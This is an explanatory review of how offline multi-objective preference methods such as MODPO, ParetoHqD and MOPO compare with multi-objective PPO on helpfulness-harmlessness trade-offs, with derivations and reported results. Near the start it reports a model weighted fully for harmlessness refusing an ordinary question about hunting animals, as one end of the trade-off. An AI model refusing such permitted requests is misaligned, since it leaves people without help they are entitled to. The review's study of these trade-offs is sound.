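# How well offline multi-objective preference methods match the Pareto fronts of multi-objective PPO

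## The two kinds of training and the fronts they produce

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model for several qualities that conflict with each other. Helpfulness and harmlessness are the classic pair, because a thorough answer to a dangerous question helps the person who asked but may hurt someone else, while a refusal is safe but unhelpful. Each quality is an objective with its own reward or preference labels. A preference vector, w, contains weights that sum to 1 and set how much each objective counts. Developers can train for a given w with reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new responses and receives scores for them, or with an offline method, which learns from a fixed set of responses and usually needs less computation.

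In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) show how the weights change a model's answer. They asked a seven-billion-parameter (7B) model, "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, turkeys, elk, moose and bear. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

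None of these answers suits everybody. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) contrast children, who need a very safe assistant, with chemists, who know the hazards and want the help. A developer who serves both needs a range of compromises between safety and helpfulness, so a comparison of training methods has to cover the whole range each method produces, not single models.

### Preference data and reward models

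Both kinds of training start from a model that has already undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. In the standard recipe, developers sample two responses to the same prompt from this model and ask labelers which they prefer. Each record holds a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. For several objectives, labelers judge each quality separately, so a pair can carry opposite labels if one response is more helpful and the other is more harmless. The public BeaverTails dataset has this form. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 10,000 of its examples for the safety experiments in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*.

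Turning choices into numbers takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which every response has a hidden reward r and the chance that a labeler prefers one response depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Because only gaps enter the formula, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. A reward model is a network that estimates r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the common design as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that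 outputs a single number, fitted to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A reward model's score is a proxy for human judgement, and it is most reliable on text that resembles the model's training data.

### The goal that both kinds share

For a chosen w, the standard formulation looks for the model π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

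The first term is a weighted sum of the rewards, averaged over the model's own responses. Combining rewards this way is called linear scalarization. If a response scores 2 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, its combined reward is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4.

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref, which is normally the SFT model. The distance is measured by KL divergence, which is the average, over responses generated by the new model, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new model divided by its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety by preventing the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers,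 as it can without the penalty. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the model move further from π_ref to increase its reward.

### Multi-objective PPO

Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback, or MORLHF, pursues this goal directly. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Train one reward model for each objective.
2. Choose a preference vector w and load the SFT model.
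3. Let the current model generate responses to a batch of prompts.
4. Score each response with every reward model, take the weighted sum, and subtract β times the log-probability ratio between the current model and the SFT model.
5. Update the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely, then go back to step 3 with the updated model.
6. When training has converged, save the model and return to step 2 with the next w.

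The responses in step 3 are on-policy data, meaning that the current version of the model being trained generates them, so the scores always reflect its current behavior. Step 5 needs reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), and ordinary gradient methods cannot differentiate through picking one.

The usual algorithm for step 5 is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for robotics simulations and video games. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of samples and making several passes of updates over it. A second component, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect, and the advantage A estimates how much better or worse a choice turned out than that prediction. For each choice, PPO maximizes

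$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where ρ is the probability of the choice under the updated model divided by its probability when the batch was collected. The clipping limits each step. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 10%, the token turned out well, and ε is 0.2. Raising the probability to 12% improves the objective; raising it further earns nothing until a new batch arrives.

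Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of PPO's clipping limit, ε, on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and −0.39 without any clipping or penalty. The negative average was largely due to one task on which training ended far below random behaviour. PPO is sensitive to such settings, so a poorly configured run can make reinforcement learning look worse than it is.

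One pass through steps 2 to 5 produces one model for one preference vector. Lee and colleagues evaluated two-objective fronts at eleven vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, which took eleven PPO runs. A coarser grid needs fewer runs but can miss much of the front. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out that small changes in the weights may change the solution considerably, so in practice the number of models needed approaches one for every possible preference.

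### DPO and the offline family

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the generation loop. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the penalized goal, for a single reward r, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The optimal model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward, and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller β makes the optimal model favor the higher-reward response more strongly. For example, if there are only two possible responses, the starting model gives each a probability of 50%, and the first has a reward 1 point higher, then the optimal model picks the first 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1.

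Nobody can use this formula directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the model in training, π_θ, the starting model and the labeled pairs. Let h(y) be the log ratio of a response's probabilities under the two models:

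$$h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss assigns each response in a pair a 50% probability of being preferred. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks incorrectly and almost none to pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

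*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the starting model in the denominator of h imposes the KL constraint implicitly, and that β keeps its old meaning. The loss therefore has no separate KL term. If labelers prefer the first of two responses 73% of the time, the implied reward gap is 1, and the loss is lowest when β times the difference in log ratios equals 1. That difference is 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.1, so the same labels move the model further when β is smaller.

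In theory, PPO and DPO therefore have the same optimum, provided that the Bradley–Terry model describes the labels and the pairs contain enough information to determine the reward. When an experiment finds a difference, the likely causes are the finite set of pairs, errors in the reward models, and training that stopped before reaching the optimum.

Plain DPO handles one set of labels. Four extensions make up most of the offline family for several objectives:

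- Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), from Zhou and colleagues, trains on one objective's pairs and adds the other objectives to the DPO loss as a reward margin.
- Weighted DPO losses train on all the objectives' pairs together and weight each objective's loss by w.
- DPO soups train one DPO model per objective and then average the models' parameters in the proportions that w gives, an idea that Zhou and colleagues took from Rame and colleagues, who had applied it to PPO-trained models.
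- Rewards-in-Context (RiC), from Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, writes each response's reward scores into its prompt, fine-tunes the model on the result, and later asks for the scores it wants.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, for any given w, the MODPO loss has the same optimal model as MORLHF. They present weighted losses and soups only as approximations to that model. RiC imitates scored examples instead of optimizing the penalized reward. It is also not purely offline. Yang and colleagues found few examples near the best combinations of rewards in the original data, so they added a stage in which the model generates new responses and is fine-tuned further on those that score well on at least one objective.

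The methods also differ in how many models a developer must train. The last column below gives this number for two objectives and the eleven preference vectors of Lee and colleagues, excluding reward models.

| Method | Learns from | New responses during training | Language models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | Weighted reward scores | Throughout | 11 |
| MODPO | One objective's pairs, plus a reward margin | None | 11 |
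| Weighted DPO losses | Both objectives' pairs | None | 11 |
| DPO soups | One objective's pairs per model | None | 2 |
| RiC | Responses with their scores | In a later stage | 1 |

Like offline methods, PPO can cover a front without training a separate model for each trade-off. Rame and colleagues cover a front by averaging two PPO-trained models. Zhong and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues, use PPO to train a single conditioned model, which takes w as an input and serves every trade-off. Comparing RiC with eleven separate PPO runs therefore changes both the learning method and the number of models.

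### Dominance, fronts and their measurement

If an evaluator scores each trained model on every objective, each model's scores define a point. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. With two objectives, (3, 3) dominates (2, 2), but neither (3, 3) nor (1, 5) dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of achievable points that no other achievable point dominates, so no objective can improve from a point on the front without another getting worse.

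Nobody knows the true Pareto front of a language model. Rame and colleagues note that a better starting model, better data or better settings could always push it outward, so the front is meaningful only for a given training procedure. They compare methods while holding everything else constant. Experiments report the empirical front, which consists of the undominated points among those a method reached.

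Linear scalarization can miss part of a front. Suppose three models score (1, 5), (5, 1) and (2.5, 2.5) on two objectives. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but no weights select it. With equal weights it scores 2.5 and the others score 3, and with any other weights it still scores 2.5 while one of the others scores more than 3. Zhong and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the model can represent every possible distribution over responses. Their proof relies on mixing models. A model that tossed a coin for each prompt to decide which of the two extreme models to answer as would average (3, 3), which dominates (2.5, 2.5), so points like this cannot be on the true front. A real network trained for a limited time may not learn that mixture, so empirical fronts can include such points.

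Hypervolume condenses a front into one number. It is the area, or with three objectives the volume, of the region between the front and a fixed reference point that is worse than every point on the front. Take the points (1, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 1) with the reference point (0, 0). Each point spans a rectangle from the origin, and the rectangles overlap, so the area has to be counted in vertical strips:

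- from 0 to 1 on the first objective, the front reaches a height of 5, for an area of 5;
- from 1 to 3 it reaches 3, for an area of 6;
- from 3 to 5 it reaches 1, for an area of 2.

The hypervolume is 5 + 6 + 2 = 13. Adding a model at (2, 2) leaves it at 13, since that point lies inside the area already counted. Moving the middle point from (3, 3) to (4, 4) raises it to 5 + 12 + 1 = 18. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) attributes the measure's popularity to the fact that a set of points that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume. However, a front with a larger hypervolume than another can still be worse in places.

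The hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Lee and colleagues place it slightly below the worst score that any method obtained on each objective. Rame and colleagues measure from an ideal point on the far side of the front, so a smaller hypervolume is better in their results. Hypervolumes from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same scores, reference point and direction.

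Front coverage describes how widely and how evenly a method's points spread along the front. Width is the distance between the extremes. Zhong and colleagues measure evenness by spacing, which is the standard deviation of the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour. In the example every point is about 2.83 from its nearest neighbour, so the spacing is 0, which is perfectly even. Lee and colleagues cite an older finding from the optimization literature that evenly spaced weights can still produce very uneven points, with several models crowded into one corner and a gap where a user might want a compromise.

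Divergence from the starting SFT model also matters, because two methods can reach the same rewards while one moves much further from it. Zhou and colleagues argue that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily desirable if the KL divergence is much higher. They therefore plot each reward against KL divergence, in addition to the usual front of one reward against the other.

Like most published comparisons, those by Zhou and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues used 7B models, two or three objectives and automatic scoring. In this setting, an offline method and multi-objective PPO can be compared by training both from the same starting model on the same objectives and evaluating the resulting models with the same scorer. The questions are then whether either set of models dominates the other or the fronts cross, and how much computation each set took.

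## The case that offline methods match or beat multi-objective PPO

Supporters of offline methods argue that some offline losses have the same optimum as MORLHF, so in theory a developer loses nothing by choosing the simpler training procedure. They also point to experiments in which offline methods produced fronts as good as those of multi-objective PPO, or better. Zhou and colleagues made both arguments when they introduced MODPO. They describe reinforcement learning as unstable and resource-heavy, and say that conflicting objectives make these problems worse. MODPO trains on stored pairs with an ordinary classification loss, so it needs no value function and generates no responses during training.

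### How the MODPO loss works

MODPO needs preference pairs for at least one objective, k, and a reward model for each of the others. In their main safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues used helpfulness as k and a reward model for harmlessness. The derivation follows DPO's but replaces the single reward with a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards.

1. Let π* be the optimal model for the preference vector w. DPO's formula for the reward in terms of the optimal model then gives the combined reward:

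$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

2. Separate objective k from the rest and solve for its reward. The subscript −k stands for all the objectives except k:

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \mathbf{w}_{-k}^{\top}\mathbf{r}_{-k}(x,y)\Big]$$

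3. Put the gap between the two responses' values of r_k into the Bradley–Terry model. As in DPO, the term with Z(x) cancels.

4. Replace π* with the model in training, and replace the unknown rewards of the other objectives with scores from reward models, written r̂. Then fit the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

With h(y) again standing for the log ratio, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,] - m\Big)\Big]$$

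$$m = \frac{1}{w_k}\,\mathbf{w}_{-k}^{\top}\big(\hat{\mathbf{r}}_{-k}(x,y_w) - \hat{\mathbf{r}}_{-k}(x,y_l)\big)$$

The quantity m is the reward margin. If objective k has all the weight, m is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's.

For example, suppose that helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5 and β is 0.1. Labelers prefer answer A to answer B for helpfulness 73% of the time, which implies a helpfulness gap of 1, but the harmlessness model scores A 2 points below B. The margin for A over B is then −2, and the loss is lowest when 0.2 times the difference in log ratios, plus 2, equals 1, so the difference is −5. MODPO makes A less likely relative to B, although most labelers chose A. The combined reward gives the same result, because the gap is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and dividing by β gives −5. If A had instead scored 2 points higher than B on harmlessness, the difference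 would have been +15.

The loss divides by w_k, so it is undefined when the weight on objective k is zero. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in the safety experiments by using a DPO-trained model as the harmlessness reward model. They used its log ratio to the starting model as the harmlessness score, and the model itself as the end of the front where harmlessness has all the weight.

A developer trains the margin reward models once and reuses them for every w, so each additional model takes about as much compute as a DPO run. The method requires changing two lines of existing DPO code. Zhou and colleagues plotted training accuracy for the two losses and found similar curves, which they present as evidence that the margin does not make training less stable.

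### What "the same optimal solutions" assumes

Zhou and colleagues state that MODPO "theoretically yields the same optimal solutions as MORLHF". They prove that subtracting a margin does not restrict the rewards that the loss can represent. For any fixed function g of the prompt and response, every reward function can be written as β times some model's log ratio, minus g, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the labels nor the optimal model. If g is the weighted reward of the other objectives, the model that perfectly fits the labels for objective k also maximizes the full weighted sum under the KL penalty.

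This result needs three conditions.

- **Exact rewards.** The proof uses the true rewards of the other objectives, while the loss uses estimates. In the example above, an error of 1 point in the harmlessness gap would shift the optimal difference in log ratios by 5. MORLHF has the same weakness if it uses the same reward model. It also needs a reward model for objective k, which MODPO learns from the labels directly.
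- **Enough data.** The pairs must determine the reward gap between any two responses that the starting model could give to a prompt. Ten thousand pairs cover a tiny part of that space, and the loss does not directly constrain the model on the rest.
- **Full optimization.** The network must be flexible enough to represent the optimum, and training must reach it. The same goes for the PPO runs on the other side of the comparison.

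If all three hold, the two methods tie. They have the same optimum, so when MODPO's front beats MORLHF's, MODPO has come closer to that optimum.

### The MODPO experiments

Zhou and colleagues started the safety experiments from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model that had generated the responses in BeaverTails. They trained on their 10,000 BeaverTails items, whose prompts are designed to provoke harmful answers, at six evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1. They ran the comparison with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) and a stronger one (β = 0.5).

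For the first test, Zhou and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, that the BeaverTails team had trained on the full dataset and published. They treated these models as oracles, using them to relabel every pair and later to score the trained language models. MODPO and MORLHF both had to infer the rewards from the new labels. With human labels, a method could learn the labelers' preferences well and still score badly if the scorer's preferences differed, so the test used the same reward models for labeling and scoring.

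MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of β. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and MORLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO has to find good responses by sampling them. It can easily find refusals, which are harmless, but has more trouble finding helpful answers to difficult prompts.

At β = 0.1, the two methods had equally efficient fronts of reward against KL divergence, so MODPO did not get its rewards by moving further from the starting model. At β = 0.5, MODPO's lead was larger, but its models had also moved somewhat further from the starting model, which may explain part of the lead.

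MODPO also beat DPO soups and weighted DPO losses at both values of β. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of its lead over weighted losses to training on one objective at a time instead of on two noisy sets of labels at once. They also tried taking the margin from helpfulness instead of harmlessness, and using a conventional reward model instead of a DPO-trained one. No version strictly dominated the others, so the result does not seem to depend on these choices.

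A second safety test used the original human labels and AI judges, at β = 0.1. GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of each model's answers with that of the starting model's. GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness in the same way, because asking GPT-4 to do so for such prompts violated its content policy. MODPO again had the better front, this time measured by win rates against the starting model, and used less GPU time.

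The other task was long-form question answering, with a 7B LLaMA model writing answers from Wikipedia passages. The dataset, QA-Feedback, contains human preferences between answers and annotations of three kinds of error: irrelevant or repetitive text, incorrect facts, and missing information. Zhou and colleagues paired overall preference with relevance, factuality and completeness in turn, and trained at four weights with β at 0.5. MODPO beat MORLHF in all three pairings at similar KL divergence.

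The gaps were widest for relevance and factuality. The reward models for these two give +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, depending on whether they detect an error. Zhou and colleagues think that combining these scores with the continuous preference score made PPO's gradients noisier. The gap was smaller, but still present, for completeness, which has a continuous score.

On this task, the reward models used in training were also used for evaluation, so MORLHF scored lower than MODPO on the same rewards that PPO was directly maximizing. If another model earns a higher weighted reward at the same KL divergence, the PPO model has not reached the optimum of its own objective. The result is good evidence that MODPO was easier to train in this setup, but the PPO runs may also have been poorly tuned.

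Zhou and colleagues then tested three objectives with ten preference vectors. One test combined relevance, factuality and completeness, none of which came with preference pairs. MODPO can still work if the pairs have random labels. Random labels imply a reward gap of zero, so they add no objective, and the loss is lowest when β times the difference in log ratios equals the gap in the combined reward. A model can score well on both factuality and completeness by copying passages from the source, so these two objectives hardly conflict. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced completeness with overall preference in a further test. MODPO's front dominated MORLHF's in both tests, by a large margin in the second.

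Zhou and colleagues note that they did not test MODPO on multi-turn dialogue or mathematical reasoning.

### ParetoHqD and the largest reported gap

Because MODPO and MORLHF share an optimum, MODPO can at best tie with a perfect PPO run. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that an offline method can do better by abandoning the weighted sum. They object that, with equal weights, a response that scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two objectives gets the same total as one that scores 0.5 on both, although the two suit very different users. They also object that a weighted sum misses any part of the front that curves inward. The proof by Zhong and colleagues resolves this second problem for a sufficiently flexible model. But ParetoHqD uses preferences to select individual training examples, and the proof does not apply there because a single response cannot be a mixture of two others.

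Gu and colleagues also criticize the practice of training on all the available data. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 prompts with responses, most responses have middling scores, and few are both very helpful and very harmless. A model trained on everything mostly learns to produce the middling kind. ParetoHqD instead fine-tunes on a small set of the best examples for each preference vector:

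1. Score every response in the dataset with the reward models.
2. Collect the responses that no other response dominates. If there are too few, set them aside, find the undominated responses among those that remain, and add these to the collection. Repeat until it is large enough.
3. Turn the preference vector into a direction. The line starts at the ideal point, which combines the highest score on every objective, and runs through a compromise point set by w.
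4. Choose the 100 collected responses closest to the line, and fine-tune the base model on them.
5. Use three of the resulting models (the two extremes and the balanced one) to answer 10,000 prompts each. Select the best of these responses in the same way, and fine-tune each model further on the 50 that best match its preference.

For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and the weights are 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, the compromise point is (0.8, 0.2). The line from (1, 1) to that point passes through (0.9, 0.6), so step 4 favors responses that lose a little harmlessness and a larger amount of helpfulness.

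Step 5 makes ParetoHqD only partly offline, like RiC. Gu and colleagues added the step because training on 100 examples risks overfitting, and it produced a better front than the first stage alone.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF with Llama-2 7B, using one public reward model for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. The baselines included Rewarded Soups, which is Rame and colleagues' parameter-averaging method, and multi-objective decoding (MOD), which combines the next-token predictions of models trained by reinforcement learning.

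| Method | Source of training signal | Preference vectors | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | Reinforcement learning | 5 | 0.3777 |
| Rewarded Soups | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 0.3605 |
| MOD | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 0.3545 |
| MODPO | Stored pairs and a reward margin | 5 | 0.5074 |
| RiC | Scored responses, some newly generated | 11 | 0.6325 |
| ParetoHqD | Selected responses, some newly generated | 11 | 0.7526 |

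ParetoHqD's hypervolume is almost exactly twice MORLHF's. Gu and colleagues used eleven preference vectors for ParetoHqD, RiC and Rewarded Soups, but only five for MORLHF and MODPO because of the compute they require. Extra points can raise a hypervolume but never lower it, so the comparison favors the first three methods. But the number of vectors cannot explain the whole pattern, because MODPO's hypervolume is 34% larger than MORLHF's with the same five vectors, and RiC and ParetoHqD are far ahead of Rewarded Soups with the same eleven.

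MORLHF also started from a model that Gu and colleagues had fine-tuned on the training set, while ParetoHqD started from the base model. The table therefore compares whole training procedures, and part of the gap may come from that fine-tuning. Many of the baselines' answers were also repetitive or only a few words long, a sign of poor training that hypervolume does not show.

ParetoHqD also had the best front on a second task, summarizing Reddit posts, which was scored on summary quality and faithfulness to the post. RiC's points were poorly spread there. Gu and colleagues attribute this to how RiC turns weights into requested scores. With two objectives, RiC requests the maximum score for any objective weighted above 0.5, so many different preferences lead to similar requests. ParetoHqD also did well in a test with three objectives, including humor. MODPO was not included in that test because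 the humor objective had no preference pairs.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the preference direction mattered by comparing the first stage of ParetoHqD with a version that picked the 100 examples with the highest weighted sums. The weighted version covered less of the front. They then built a subset of HH-RLHF whose front curves inward, and the weighted version selected no examples from the curved region. These results support their argument about choosing data, but they do not show that the weighted sum limited MORLHF, which applies the sum to rewards during training and never selects examples from a dataset.

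### MOPO and the inherited win over MORLHF

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, also reject weights, on the ground that users rarely know what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice. Their method, MOPO, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML, maximizes one primary objective and sets a minimum for each of the others:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[q_j(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] \ge b_j \;\text{ for each secondary objective } j$$

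Here y comes from the model in training and y′ from the model that generated the dataset. The function p is the probability that a labeler prefers y to y′ on the primary objective, q_j is the same probability for secondary objective j, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. If helpfulness is primary and the threshold b for harmlessness is 0.6, the model should be as helpful as possible while winning at least 60% of harmlessness comparisons against the dataset's answers. Raising the threshold in steps traces a front.

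MOPO solves the problem by giving each secondary objective a multiplier, λ, which rises when the objective is below its threshold and falls when the objective is above it. For a given λ, the optimal model increases the probability of responses with a high value of p + λq. MOPO therefore still uses a weighted sum, but the algorithm finds the weights, and the sum contains win probabilities instead of rewards.

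Training uses only the stored preferences. Each round of updates computes how much more likely the optimal model would make each stored response, then trains the model to imitate the responses in those proportions. A finite dataset can make a threshold look satisfied when it is not, so MOPO checks a pessimistic estimate of q. It also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model in training and resets the thresholds to a fraction of what that version achieved.

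Agnihotri and colleagues compared MOPO with RiC, MODPO and PARM, which trains one preference-conditioned reward model to guide generation. The table gives each method's normalized helpfulness and harmlessness scores, in that order, averaged over five runs.

| Starting model | RiC | PARM | MODPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.43, 0.41 |
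| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.43, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO dominates MODPO on all five models and RiC on four. On the fifth, Llama, RiC is ahead by 0.01 on harmlessness. PARM dominates MOPO on Mistral. Most standard deviations were between 0.02 and 0.05, so the smallest gaps mean little. Each entry is a single point, and for RiC, PARM and MODPO it is the best that Agnihotri and colleagues found across preference vectors. They plotted full fronts only for phi-1.5, the smallest model, where MOPO's front matched or beat those of RiC and PARM.

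These comparisons do not include MORLHF. Agnihotri and colleagues justify using RiC by describing it as a state-of-the-art method that already "outperforms" Rewarded Soups and MORLHF. Their argument therefore rests on MOPO beating RiC, which beat MORLHF in earlier work.

The first link has some independent support, since Gu and colleagues also found that RiC did much better than MORLHF on HH-RLHF. But the inference holds only if RiC's lead carries over to new starting models, training settings and scorers. Gu and colleagues used Llama-2 7B, which is not among the five models in the MOPO experiments. If the PPO runs in the earlier comparisons were weak, the error carries into every later paper that relies on them and can't be detected there. The ranking is also disputed, because Lee and colleagues report that a single PPO-trained model dominates RiC.

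The MOPO paper reports reinforcement learning results only for a three-objective test on Zephyr-7B, with a separate model trained on each reward. The helpfulness model scored 0.76 for helpfulness, −0.42 for humor and −0.23 for harmlessness, while MOPO scored 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17. The humor and harmlessness models also each had the highest score on their own objective and negative scores on the other two. None of the offline methods came close to these extremes. The test did not include reinforcement learning on a weighted reward, as in MORLHF, so it doesn't show how good a compromise that would have found.

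### Comparisons within the offline family

Two other offline papers from 2026 deliberately avoid reinforcement learning. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method that improves on weighted DPO losses. A weighted loss adds up the objectives' gradients, the directions in which each objective would change the model, and the sum can help one objective while harming another. RACO adds a correction toward a direction that helps both, and limits each objective's share of the correction to that objective's weight. Without this limit, the correction tended to favor the objective that the user cared about less.

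Chen and colleagues tested RACO on Reddit summaries, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. The labels for the two objectives conflicted in 60% of the 92,858 examples, where the better summary was also the longer one. Across five weightings of the objectives, RACO had the outermost front on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. It also achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails. The baselines were weighted DPO losses and AMoPO, another fully offline method. They did not include PPO, because Chen and colleagues excluded methods that sample new responses during training as not directly comparable.

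*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) likewise compares only lightweight methods, and excludes both reinforcement learning and MODPO because they require extra training. Its algorithm also combines the gradients of several DPO losses, and gives more weight to objectives that seem further from their optimum. It takes no preference vector and produces one model per run, so there is no front to compare. It was tested on four objectives from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, with GPT-4o judging each model's output against the best response in the dataset. The net win rate (wins minus losses) rose by 2.3 percentage points from 13.8% for Gemma-2-2B, and by 4.7 points for the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

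Other work focuses on data selection. *VC-Soup* (2026) filters the preference pairs before training separate DPO models and merging them. The merged model scored 2.199 for helpfulness and 0.568 for harmlessness, while a DPO model trained only for helpfulness scored 2.371 and −2.555, so the merged model was much more harmless and only slightly less helpful. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) selects the pairs that are most useful for DPO, and achieved higher average rewards than random selection and two other selection methods in every setting. These results show that better data can improve an offline front, but they don't show how either method compares with PPO, because the baselines were other DPO variants.

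*LLMdoctor* (2026) includes multi-objective PPO among its baselines, trained on an adjustable weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness rewards. However, LLMdoctor steers a model while it generates text, so comparing the two does not test offline training. Among these papers, only those by Zhou and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues directly compare the front of an offline or mostly offline method with MORLHF's.

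## The case that well-trained reinforcement learning stays ahead

If few responses in a dataset are both helpful and harmless, an offline method has little to learn from at that part of the front. In reinforcement learning, the model can produce such a response by chance and learn from its high score. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that RiC is limited in how far it can push the front outward, because it learns which responses go with which scores but has no explicit step for raising the scores. The contrast is less sharp than the paper suggests, because RiC's later stage fine-tunes the model on its own best new responses.

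Supporters of reinforcement learning can also explain the experiments in which MORLHF did worse. MORLHF has the same optimum as MODPO, so a loss to MODPO suggests a problem in the PPO training. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 change that training, and the strongest results come from MAESTRO, the conditioned model that Lee and colleagues trained with PPO.

### How MAESTRO trains one model for every preference

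MAESTRO (Multi-objective Alignment via End-to-end Steering and Robust Optimization) puts the preference vector in the prompt. For w = (0.8, 0.2), the prompt begins "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Next comes a system message with a description of each objective and an instruction to favor those with higher weights, followed by the user's question. The trade-off can be adjusted by changing the numbers, without further training.

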